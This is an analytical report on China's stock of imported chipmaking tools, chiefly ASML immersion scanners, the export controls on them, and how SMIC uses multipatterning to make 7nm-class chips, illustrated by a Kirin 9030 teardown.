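# China's Installed Chipmaking Tools and the Advanced AI Chip Capacity They Can Support

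## From chipmaking tools to AI chips: the question and the basic terms

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank discs of silicon into computer chips. China builds some of its own but buys most of them abroad, mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. In 2023 Chinese suppliers provided 9.6 per cent by value of the equipment bought in China, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, which also cites an industry estimate of 15 per cent. Since 2019 the three countries' governments have restricted more and more of this trade. The restrictions mainly affect new sales, and the machines already in Chinese factories still work. How many advanced chips can those machines make, and how long could they keep making them if foreign supply stopped? The answer largely determines how much computing power for artificial intelligence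 China can produce without foreign chips.

Several companies appear throughout this report. The Dutch company ASML is a leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, and the only maker of the most advanced kind. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Hua Hong is another Chinese foundry group, whose unit HLMC makes logic chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and depends on SMIC to make them. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest maker of memory chips.

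### Wafers, dies and accelerators

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern chip factories, called fabs. A fab builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The word "chip" can mean either a bare die or the finished device in its package. This makes chip counts ambiguous, because one finished AI chip may contain several dies.

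An AI accelerator is a packaged device built to do the arithmetic of AI models in bulk. Logic dies do the calculating, using data held in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) dies. An accelerator needs data faster than the wiring of an ordinary circuit board can deliver it, so most use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the logic. The logic and the HBM both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing.

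A single logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Designers therefore now place two or more dies side by side. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two logic dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each. Blackwell, from the American designer Nvidia, has two much larger logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

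### What the tools do

A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material, the resist, and a lithography machine (a scanner) projects a pattern onto it through a mask. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool removes the exposed film. Metrology tools then check whether the lines have the right width and measure how accurately the new layer lines up with the one beneath, a quantity called overlay. Other machines look for defects, implant ions, heat the wafer or clean it.

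A production line needs all of these in the right proportions, so counting scanners alone does not measure capacity. The market-research firm TrendForce says in *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) that a shortage of one type may not halt an existing line, but it can delay expansion and complicate the allocation of equipment.

Scanners still get most of the attention because their wavelength limits how fine a pattern they can print. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, a wavelength about fourteen times shorter. Glass lenses absorb EUV light, so these machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. An EUV machine can print in one exposure some layers that require multipatterning on an immersion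 scanner, which means several exposures or extra deposition and etch steps. Multipatterning uses more tool time per wafer and requires accurate alignment between patterns, known as overlay, because a misplaced second pattern spoils the first.

Chinese fabs make chips called 7nm, although they have no EUV machines in production. Process names, or "nodes", once corresponded roughly to a dimension on the chip, but a 7nm chip need not have any feature that measures seven nanometres. Transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and N3P, a 3nm-class process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, at about 224 million. If the names were real lengths, a 3nm process would be more than five times as dense as a 7nm one, but N3P is only about twice as dense as N+3. Epoch AI also labels N+3 inconsistently, calling it a 7nm node at one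 point and a 5–7nm equivalent at another.

### From tools to computing power

Getting from a stock of tools to an amount of computing takes four conversions. Tools set how many wafers a fab can start each month. Wafers yield working dies, dies and memory go into packaged accelerators, and the accelerators add up to a total of computing power. For the middle of the chain the arithmetic is

accelerators per month = (wafers per month × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ logic dies per accelerator) × packaging yield

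where die yield is the share of dies that work and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. The formula holds only if there is enough memory to go with the logic.

An example with invented round numbers shows how to convert wafers into computing power. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 whole dies of 400 square millimetres, so 1,000 wafers hold 140,000. If half of them work, there are 70,000 usable dies, enough for 35,000 accelerators with two dies each. If 90% of the packages survive assembly, 31,500 accelerators remain. The usual unit for comparing the computing power of different chips is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and at that rate the 1,000 wafers yield roughly 16,000 H100-equivalents.

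Each conversion has its own losses. The largest uncertainty in converting tools to wafers is how many imported machines are running. CSIS notes that in July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, described Chinese customers as struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests that many tools were still awaiting installation. The size of the stock is a separate, disputed estimate. Installed tools lose hours to maintenance, and multipatterning needs several passes for a single layer. Many installed tools also make older kinds of chips.

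Defects cause the main loss between wafers and working dies. They are scattered more or less at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei switched to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400.

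One faulty packaging step may ruin every good die and memory stack in the package. A shortage of HBM leaves working logic dies without memory to be packaged with. Epoch AI considers HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's output in 2026. If so, making more logic wafers alone would not produce more HBM-equipped accelerators. In Epoch AI's model, an accelerator is finished five months after production of its memory wafer starts, so capacity added late in a year contributes little to that year's total.

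The last conversion, into H100-equivalents, compares chips by their theoretical peak computing speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. The two versions of the Ascend 950, for example, count the same because they share the same compute die, although one moves 4 terabytes of data a second to and from memory and the other 1.6. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to perform worse in practice than this comparison suggests, because their software is less mature.

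It is hard to work out how much chipmaking tools in China produced from the number of AI chips shipped. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's past shipments therefore overstate what tools in China produced.

### Export controls up to the end of 2024

The Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials tried to block the sale but could not do so under their own rules, because the machine's US content fell below the 25 per cent threshold for American jurisdiction. They lobbied the Dutch instead, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML continued to ship older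 types of scanner. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. According to CSIS, the restriction covered items "uniquely required" for nodes of 10nm and below, which left out equipment that older processes also use.

Much broader American rules came on 7 October 2022. They required licences for goods bound for Chinese fabs that made any of the following:

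- logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below with non-planar transistors (those that rise above the silicon surface);
- DRAM with a half-pitch, or half the distance between repeating lines, of 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

Under the rules set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), license applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned fabs were reviewed case by case. The rules also restricted the help that American citizens and companies could give these fabs. Chinese fabs making older chips could still buy most equipment, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers did not yet face matching rules at home.

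Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 23 types of equipment covered by them, including 11 for deposition and four for lithography. The controls formally apply to every destination and require a licence rather than banning sales.

The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. They required ASML to obtain a licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners but left its other DUV systems free of Dutch control, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) explained. Shipments continued at first because the government had licensed sales of two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, during 2023. It had partly revoked that licence by 1 January 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export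 license* (2024).

The Dutch limit left out the slightly older NXT:1980i, which SMIC used for its 7nm process, but an American update of 17 October 2023 restricted it. According to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the Dutch threshold covered scanners with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres. The American rule raised this to 2.4 nanometres and applied to machines with any US content, but only if the buyer would use them for advanced chips. SMIC could still receive the 1980i everywhere except at the two fabs where it made 7nm chips. Patel and colleagues thought this much too lenient, since a company could move a scanner between its fabs or declare a fab mature and convert it later. ASML's management expected the update to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its shipments to China. Spare parts also stayed available for tools that were not making advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and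 Security (2023) confirmed in its replies to exporters.

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing of the 1980i and the older 1970i from the United States. ASML called this a technical change, and the Dutch government stressed that case-by-case licensing was "not an export ban".

The last package of the period came on 2 December 2024. It added 24 types of tool and three types of software to the American controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also restricted HBM for the first time, including HBM made outside the United States, though some remained eligible for export under a licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also announced that American jurisdiction would extend to certain foreign-made tools containing American technology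 or chips. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), Japan and the Netherlands obtained exemptions from the tool rules and were expected to announce related controls of their own.

Under the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab that was its intended user at the time of export does not count as a transfer needing a new licence. Tools that had arrived but were not yet running could therefore still become working capacity.

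Servicing was another gap. American companies and engineers already faced limits on supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and Fortune (2024) reported in April that the US government was urging the Dutch to stop their companies from servicing sensitive machines sold before the Dutch controls. The three countries' servicing rules still differed in July 2026, when Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would extend licensing to the servicing of controlled tools.

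## How many imported tools China has, and which can make advanced chips

Published figures for China's stock of foreign chipmaking tools differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Some total what fabs in China spend on equipment. Others count the machines toolmakers have delivered, the machines running in fabs, or only the scanners that can print the finest layers of a 7nm-class chip. Spending figures are the easiest to find but the least useful for estimating AI chip capacity, because they combine scanners with furnaces and cleaning equipment. The number of scanners that can print those finest layers matters most, but ASML does not publish it, and estimating it takes several steps.

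### Spending on equipment

NBC News puts China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $10.7 billion in 2016 and about $51.1 billion in 2025, almost a fivefold rise. The industry association SEMI instead tracks how much fabs in China spend on equipment. Its series, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, rises from $6.4 billion in 2016 to $16.5 billion in 2020 and $35.5 billion in 2023. SEMI's 2016 figure is more than $4 billion below the import figure, even though total spending should exceed imports. The import figure must therefore include machines outside SEMI's definition or count purchases at a different time, so joining the two series would be a mistake.

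The toolmakers' own accounts give a third total. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the report of a congressional investigation, draws on data from five companies that together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Customers in China spent $38 billion with them in the 2024 financial year, 66 per cent more than in 2022. That includes servicing as well as new machines, and probably purchases by foreign-owned fabs in China. Only part of it paid for lithography, which accounts for nearly a quarter of equipment spending worldwide, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

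Imports from the Netherlands jumped in 2023. On the Federal Reserve's index, a three-month average, their value in November 2023 was about 2.6 times the previous peak of December 2021. Imports from Japan stayed just below their 2021 peak. Stockpiling is an obvious explanation for the Dutch increase, because the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the best immersion scanners in September 2023.

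*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) quotes a different explanation from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive. He said that ASML had filled well under half of its Chinese orders for two years because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When other customers postponed deliveries, ASML shipped the Chinese backlog, most of which dated from 2022. Both explanations could be true, since Chinese fabs may have placed the 2022 orders expecting tighter controls.

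### China's share of ASML's sales

China accounted for 29 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2023, 36 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). These percentages may not all have the same base, because CGTN (2026), citing CNBC, describes the 33 per cent as a share of system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. ASML (2026) reported total net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025. Sales to China would be nearly €11 billion if the 33 per cent is a share of that total, but considerably less if it is a share of system sales.

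The share then fell to about 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). ASML's finance chief said it recovered to 23 per cent in the third quarter (ifeng, *23%营收来自中国！阿斯麦反对DUV禁令*, 2026). ASML expects about 20 per cent for all of 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its forecasts for China have been too low before. In July 2025 it expected around 25 per cent for the year, but the final share was 33 per cent.

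China's share of ASML's revenue also understates its share of the machines. EUV machines, which ASML does not sell to China, cost between $150 million and $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The institute's estimates imply a price of roughly $55 million to $80 million for each immersion scanner. In 2024 Chinese customers therefore provided 36 per cent of ASML's revenue but took 59 per cent of its lithography machines.

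### The count of 1,400 machines

The most widely quoted count of installed machines is 1,400, which comes from a late 2023 interview with Shen Bo, ASML's China president. According to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), Shen expected ASML to have installed nearly that many in China by the end of the year.

The total includes metrology machines, which do not print anything, and dry scanners, which have air instead of water between the lens and the wafer and print coarser patterns. It may also include machines that fabs have since retired, because Shen was describing everything since ASML's first delivery to China in 1988. In *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*, the trade journalists Liang and Hsiao thought that most of ASML's machines in China might not be used for advanced processes.

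Some reports of the interview added that China would have 600 DUV machines by the end of 2025. An ASML representative told Tom's Hardware that this was a mistranslation. Shen had said that ASML hoped to be able to build 500 to 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world by the end of 2025 or the beginning of 2026. Tom's Hardware corrected the figure but kept its presumption that China had fewer than 600 lithography machines, which appears to rest on the same mistake.

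### An estimate for immersion scanners

Yearly deliveries give a better estimate. China accounted for 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to figures obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML's annual reports list 81 immersion machines shipped worldwide in 2022 and 125 in 2023. For 2024 the American Enterprise Institute uses 129, which gives about 90 machines for China that year.

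China's share of immersion tools shipped in 2025 and 2026 is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from China's share of revenue. The immersion share was about 1.55 times the revenue share in 2023 (45 against 29 per cent) and about 1.94 times in 2024 (70 against 36 per cent). The estimates below multiply the revenue shares of 33 per cent for 2025 and 20 per cent for 2026 by those two ratios. They use worldwide shipments of 130 immersion tools a year, which ASML expects for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and which is an assumption for 2025.

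| Year | Immersion scanners shipped worldwide | China's share of units | Scanners delivered to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| 2025 | about 130 (assumed) | 51–64% (estimated) | 67–83 |
| 2026 | about 130 (expected) | 31–39% (estimated) | 40–51 |

The first three rows add up to 167. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. That figure must be for immersion machines only, because the committee's figures imply that China took more than 150 dry scanners in 2024 alone. If so, about 13 immersion scanners arrived in 2021, and the two estimates agree well. Adding 2025 and 2026 brings deliveries since the start of 2021 to between 285 and 315.

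Two published counts are slightly higher. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (27 November 2026) reports that China has about 343 ASML immersion scanners. *Lithography War* (23 November 2026), by the pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein, estimates that 350 are in operation. The additional 30 to 65 or so machines could be scanners that arrived before 2021. According to Federal Reserve data, SMIC had moved into the 21–33nm range by late 2014, and it would have needed immersion scanners to do so.

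A stock of 300 to 350 immersion scanners is therefore a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. It leaves out scanners from the Japanese maker Nikon, but Nikon sold only 11 worldwide in its 2024 financial year. Chinese companies may own fewer than the estimate, because the sales data probably include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China.

The number of these scanners in use is less certain. The @lithos_graphein estimate counts them all as working, but Ball (2025) told Congress that China stockpiles imported machines or diverts them to more advanced lines. Stockpiled scanners are not yet part of the installed base.

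### Scanner models and licences

ASML's immersion models differ mainly in overlay and throughput. The export rules sort them by "dedicated chuck overlay", which is the alignment error between two layers printed with the wafer on the same chuck. Each scanner has two chucks, or moving tables, so that it can measure one wafer while exposing another.

| Models | Overlay band | Position for sales to China |
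|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | below 1.5 nm | Dutch licence required since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | 1.5 to 2.4 nm | American licence for advanced fabs from late 2023; Dutch licence since September 2024 |
| NXT:1965i | outside both bands | ASML planned shipments from late 2026 |

The NXT:2000i improves on earlier models in overlay, focus and cross-matching, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. Cross-matching is how closely different scanners agree, which matters when several machines print the layers of one wafer. The successive versions of the 1980i are the Di, Ei and Fi. The American Enterprise Institute puts the throughput of 1980i-class scanners at 275 to 330 wafers an hour and thinks most of the machines China bought in 2024 belong to this class.

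As export rules changed, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled, the House Select Committee on the CCP found. The controls denied Chinese fabs the most accurate machines but did not reduce the number of immersion scanners they received. China can still import the 1980Di even under Dutch licensing, according to the AI Futures Project.

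The NXT:1965i shows how a limit on overlay can miss an older machine. In a letter to the US secretary of state, the committee's chairman, Moolenaar (2026), says ASML had discontinued the model but planned to revive it for Chinese customers. He asks for the Dutch government to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the 1980i or, failing that, for the United States to remove the upper limit on overlay from its own rule. The second request suggests that the 1965i is too inaccurate for the US rule to cover, but ASML markets a version of it as suitable for nodes below 20nm.

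### Why a 28nm scanner can print 7nm-class layers

The finest pitch a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. Neither changes when a fab moves from 28nm to 7nm chips. A 7nm-class process reaches its finer pitch through multipatterning, which requires more passes and more accurate overlay. A fab can therefore use the same scanner for either kind of chip if the scanner's overlay is good enough.

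TSMC used the original 1980i to raise its 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis by Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Intel used the same series for its equivalent process. Patel, Ahmad and Xie argued that most deposition, etch, metrology and cleaning tools for 7nm and even 5nm also have plausible uses at 28nm. They accused SMIC of buying tools "for 28nm" and using them for 7nm.

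Older immersion scanners are less suitable for making advanced chips. The AI Futures Project describes the NXT:1950i, from 2009, as good for about 22nm with double patterning, and treats the 1980Di, from 2015, as the first model capable of 7nm. If nearly all the scanners delivered since 2021 are 1980i models or better, China has roughly 285 to 315 that could print 7nm-class layers.

Far fewer of China's immersion scanners make advanced chips than could. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners and would put 15 of them in its first 7nm fab by mid-2024. Many of China's other immersion scanners make mature logic or memory, and CXMT in particular depends on them for its DRAM. The 7nm process also uses other scanners for its less demanding layers, so a fab can save its best machines for the layers with the finest features.

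### The linked buildings at SMIC

It is hard to control how a tool is used when neighbouring fabs can pass wafers between them. SMIC has two buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed overhead track that automatically carries wafers from one to the other, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). One building is on the American Entity List and makes advanced logic. The other runs older processes and could import equipment that export rules barred the first from importing. A wafer could start in the listed building, cross the bridge for a step on a newly imported tool, and return.

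The bridge would allow SMIC to share tools in this way, but it doesn't prove that SMIC does. The analysts suggest that the two buildings share something, but give no count of wafers crossing between them. They do show that the arrangement is not unique. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up, was building a fab across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic with links to Huawei. Another new fab stood next to SMIC in Shenzhen.

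Restricted firms' orders also appear to have moved to firms not yet under restrictions. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that were not restricted until later grew by about $2 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee says only that Lam "may have" redirected these sales and does not accuse it of breaking the law.

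Evidence also suggests that many imported tools do make older chips. The same committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown only a little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips kept rising. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, fabs in China had 30 per cent of world capacity at 28nm and above in the third quarter of 2023, but less than 18 per cent between 6nm and 27nm. If China had diverted many tools to advanced chips before then, it should have had more advanced capacity than this, unless the tools were still waiting to be installed. The flexible tools are therefore better counted as capacity that China could convert to advanced chips than as capacity already making 7nm chips in secret.

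### What the Huawei-linked fabs bought

Huawei is building its own supply chain through a network of fabs that are separate companies on paper. Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, 27 per cent more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Together with SMIC and CXMT, which both work closely with Huawei, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

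The estimate was made before the year it covers had ended, and it depends on which companies are counted as part of the network. Findings from the House Select Committee on the CCP support the general picture. Three Huawei-linked companies, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The US added all three to the Entity List only in December 2024, after most of these purchases.

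Not all of that money bought capacity for AI processors, because the network also includes memory, packaging and optics. SwaySure, for example, develops DRAM. New fabs also buy most of their equipment before they produce anything, so heavy spending in 2023 and 2024 may not have led to much output in those years. But it did give the network foreign tools that later restrictions on new sales could not remove.

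### Other tools that could run short

The United States controls sales to all of China of more than three dozen types of equipment needed only for advanced production. It restricts equipment also used in older processes mainly when the buyer is on a US restricted list. Chinese fabs are therefore more likely to run short of specialised tools than of general-purpose ones. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that reaching 3–5nm with its immersion scanners would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to be economical.

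The extra steps in multipatterning increase the need for etch and deposition tools. Chinese suppliers are already strong in common types of etching. Patel and colleagues expected AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, to gain sales in dielectric and copper etching regardless of what foreign governments did. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron make the cryogenic etchers used for advanced flash storage, but a shortage of these would not directly limit AI processor production.

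Atomic-layer deposition tools, which build a film one layer of atoms at a time, are harder to judge. American controls began to cover some of them in 2023. The Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier showed one at a trade fair in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but it may be far from reliable use in a fab.

Overlay metrology could become a tighter limit, because a fab that cannot measure alignment errors quickly will find them only after it has ruined wafers. KLA and ASML are important foreign suppliers of process-control equipment, and Dutch export controls now cover some measurement and inspection tools.

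China depends most clearly on a single foreign company for resist coating tracks, the machines that coat a wafer with resist, bake it and develop the pattern after exposure. Tom's Hardware reports that Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the world market in 2022. The leading Chinese supplier, Kingsemi, has reached 28nm-class tracks and is working towards 14nm. Fabs buy a track and a scanner together because the two must match mechanically and thermally, so most scanners already running should have a track. A shortage would matter most if a track failed or if a fab wanted to start using a stored scanner that had no suitable track.

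## How older lithography prints 7nm- and 5nm-class chips

The finest wires in SMIC's most advanced chips repeat every 32.5 nanometres, but an immersion scanner cannot print lines closer together than about 76 nanometres in one exposure. Chinese fabs make up the difference through multipatterning, which lengthens processing and probably lowers yields, according to *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to work out how they were made.

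### What one exposure can print

The standard formula for a scanner's resolution is

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture is the sine of the widest angle at which light from the lens reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer. In air it cannot exceed 1. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44, which allows the best immersion lenses to reach a numerical aperture of 1.35.

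The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the behaviour of the resist. Engineers can lower k1 with better technique, but for regular lines in a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. A mask with regular lines splits light into separate beams, and closer lines send the beams out at wider angles. The lens must collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines. When k1 is 0.25, two beams just fit through opposite edges of the lens, and with any finer pattern one of them misses it.

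An immersion scanner's wavelength of 193nm divided by its numerical aperture of 1.35 is 143nm. Multiplying by the minimum k1 of 0.25 gives a half-pitch of 35.7nm, or a pitch of 71.5nm. Production needs margin for errors in focus and exposure, so the practical k1 is between about 0.265 and 0.28, which gives a pitch of 76 to 80nm. An EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 would print a pitch of about 22nm at the same k1, but random variations in how the resist reacts limit fabs to much larger pitches.

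### How spacers divide a pitch

The simplest way past the limit is to print and etch one set of lines, then print and etch a second set in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. It halves the pitch, but any misalignment between the two exposures shifts every second line towards one of its neighbours.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets two lines from one exposure. With a printed pitch of 80nm, it works like this:

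1. The scanner prints lines 80nm apart, and an etch narrows them to 20nm. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a film 20nm thick, which also covers the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from flat surfaces. A strip of film, the spacer, remains against each side of every mandrel.
4. A different etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers.
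5. The spacers now stand 40nm apart, centre to centre, and act as the mask for etching the layer below.

The new lines need no second alignment, because the mandrels fix their positions. Fred Chen, who writes about lithography on the trade site SemiWiki, explains that the spacer steps are much cheaper than a second exposure because they replace a cycle of coating, baking, exposing and developing. However, the spacer steps require precise control of film thickness and etching. If the mandrels in the example come out 22nm wide, the distances between spacers alternate between 42 and 38nm, an error called pitch walking.

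Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set, so one printed line becomes four. Chen's *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* gives 19nm as the finest pitch SAQP can reach on an immersion scanner, a quarter of the 76nm the scanner can print. The final widths depend on the mandrel and two films, so pitch walking is harder to control.

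Spacers produce long, unbroken lines, which the fab has to divide into the many short wires a circuit needs. It does this with further exposures, using cut masks to remove sections of line or block masks to stop the etch from forming them. These masks have the same resolution limit as the others, so breaks that are too close together have to go on different masks. A layer of SAQP wiring can need one mask for the mandrels and up to four more for the breaks, according to Chen's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

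Spacers are also of little use for making vias, the small vertical connections between layers of wiring. A via is a hole, which is harder to print and etch than a line, and fabs usually split a dense layer of vias across several exposures.

### The Kirin 9030 teardown

The best public evidence of how SMIC uses these methods comes from the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of the chip by SemiAnalysis, whose laboratory cut thin slices through the logic and memory areas and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. Separate slices showed the fins (thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current) and the gates (electrodes that switch the current on and off). For comparison, the laboratory also examined the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes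 on N6, a 7nm-class process that uses EUV.

A few slices cannot represent a whole chip. One slice meant for the graphics logic instead went through SRAM, the memory built into the processor, which has a different layout. The slices through the TSMC chip gave a pitch of about 43nm for one wiring layer instead of the usual 40nm or so, probably because the wires there were sparse. An error of about 3nm would matter for SMIC's chip, because the pitch of the same layer is only about 2nm smaller in N+3 than in N+2.

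A teardown also cannot identify the tools that made a chip. Abt made this point in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* about SMIC's first 7nm-class product, a Bitcoin-mining chip. The analysis showed the chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but the tools had to be inferred. Patterning methods must be inferred too, but the resolution limit makes some of those inferences fairly safe. The table lists the pitches that Ahmad and Wagner found, with the pitch a scanner would have to print for each if the fab used only double patterning. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, and higher layers have higher numbers.

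| Layer | Final pitch | Printed pitch under SADP | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 nm | 64 nm | SAQP |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 65 nm | SAQP |
| M1 | 38 nm | 76 nm | SADP |
| M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | SADP |
| M3 | 44 nm | 88 nm | Double patterning |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | not needed | Single exposure |

Double patterning for the fins or M0 would require a printed pitch below even the theoretical minimum of 71.5nm, and for M1 it would require one right at the practical limit. The wire widths in M0 also suggest quadruple patterning. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) leaves four groups of slightly different line widths, while self-aligned double patterning (SADP) leaves two. The M0 wires vary between 21.5 and 24nm in a way that fits four groups, though the images resolve the widths only coarsely.

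The fins were harder to reconstruct. Fins within a transistor are about 32nm apart, but the spacing between neighbouring pairs alternates between 78 and 88nm. The fin pattern in the logic, taken alone, could have come from mandrels at two different pitches, 120 and 110nm. After comparing it with the more complicated pattern in the SRAM, Ahmad and Wagner settled on a single mandrel pitch of 128nm, which SAQP divides into a 32nm grid across the whole die. This even grid is an approximation, because neither 78 nor 88 is a multiple of 32.

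### Density without finer printing

Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million. These figures are calculated with the Bohr metric rather than by counting transistors. The metric takes the area of two common circuit blocks, a simple logic gate and a storage element called a flip-flop, and weights them 60 to 40.

Designers build such blocks from standard cells, which sit in rows of fixed height. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch. N6 and SMIC's N+3 both have a gate pitch of 57nm, but cells are 240nm high in N6 and 228nm high in N+3. The ratio of these heights, 1.053, accounts for the entire difference in density. The older N+2 has a gate pitch of 63nm and a cell height of 252nm, so on the same basis its density is about 93 million transistors per square millimetre.

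SMIC needed a finer M0 than TSMC's to get there, 32.5nm against about 40nm. It also relied on design changes that save space without finer lines:

- **Fewer fins.** Early fin-based processes gave each transistor three or four fins. N+3 uses two, which shortens the cell but reduces the current the transistor can drive.
- **Gate contacts above the transistor.** N+3 puts the electrical contact to the gate directly over the active area instead of beside it, which also shortens the cell. N6 does not do this.
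- **Narrower breaks between cells.** Older processes left two gate pitches of space to isolate neighbouring cells. N+3 leaves one, so a transistor's behaviour depends more on what lies next to it, and design software has to model the effect.

N6 also has two-fin cells and the narrower breaks, but TSMC offers designers a second set of cells, with three fins, for circuits that must run fast. The laboratory found only the two-fin set in the Kirin 9030. SMIC also fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. The extra wires make cells easier to connect, but they require an M1 pitch of 38nm.

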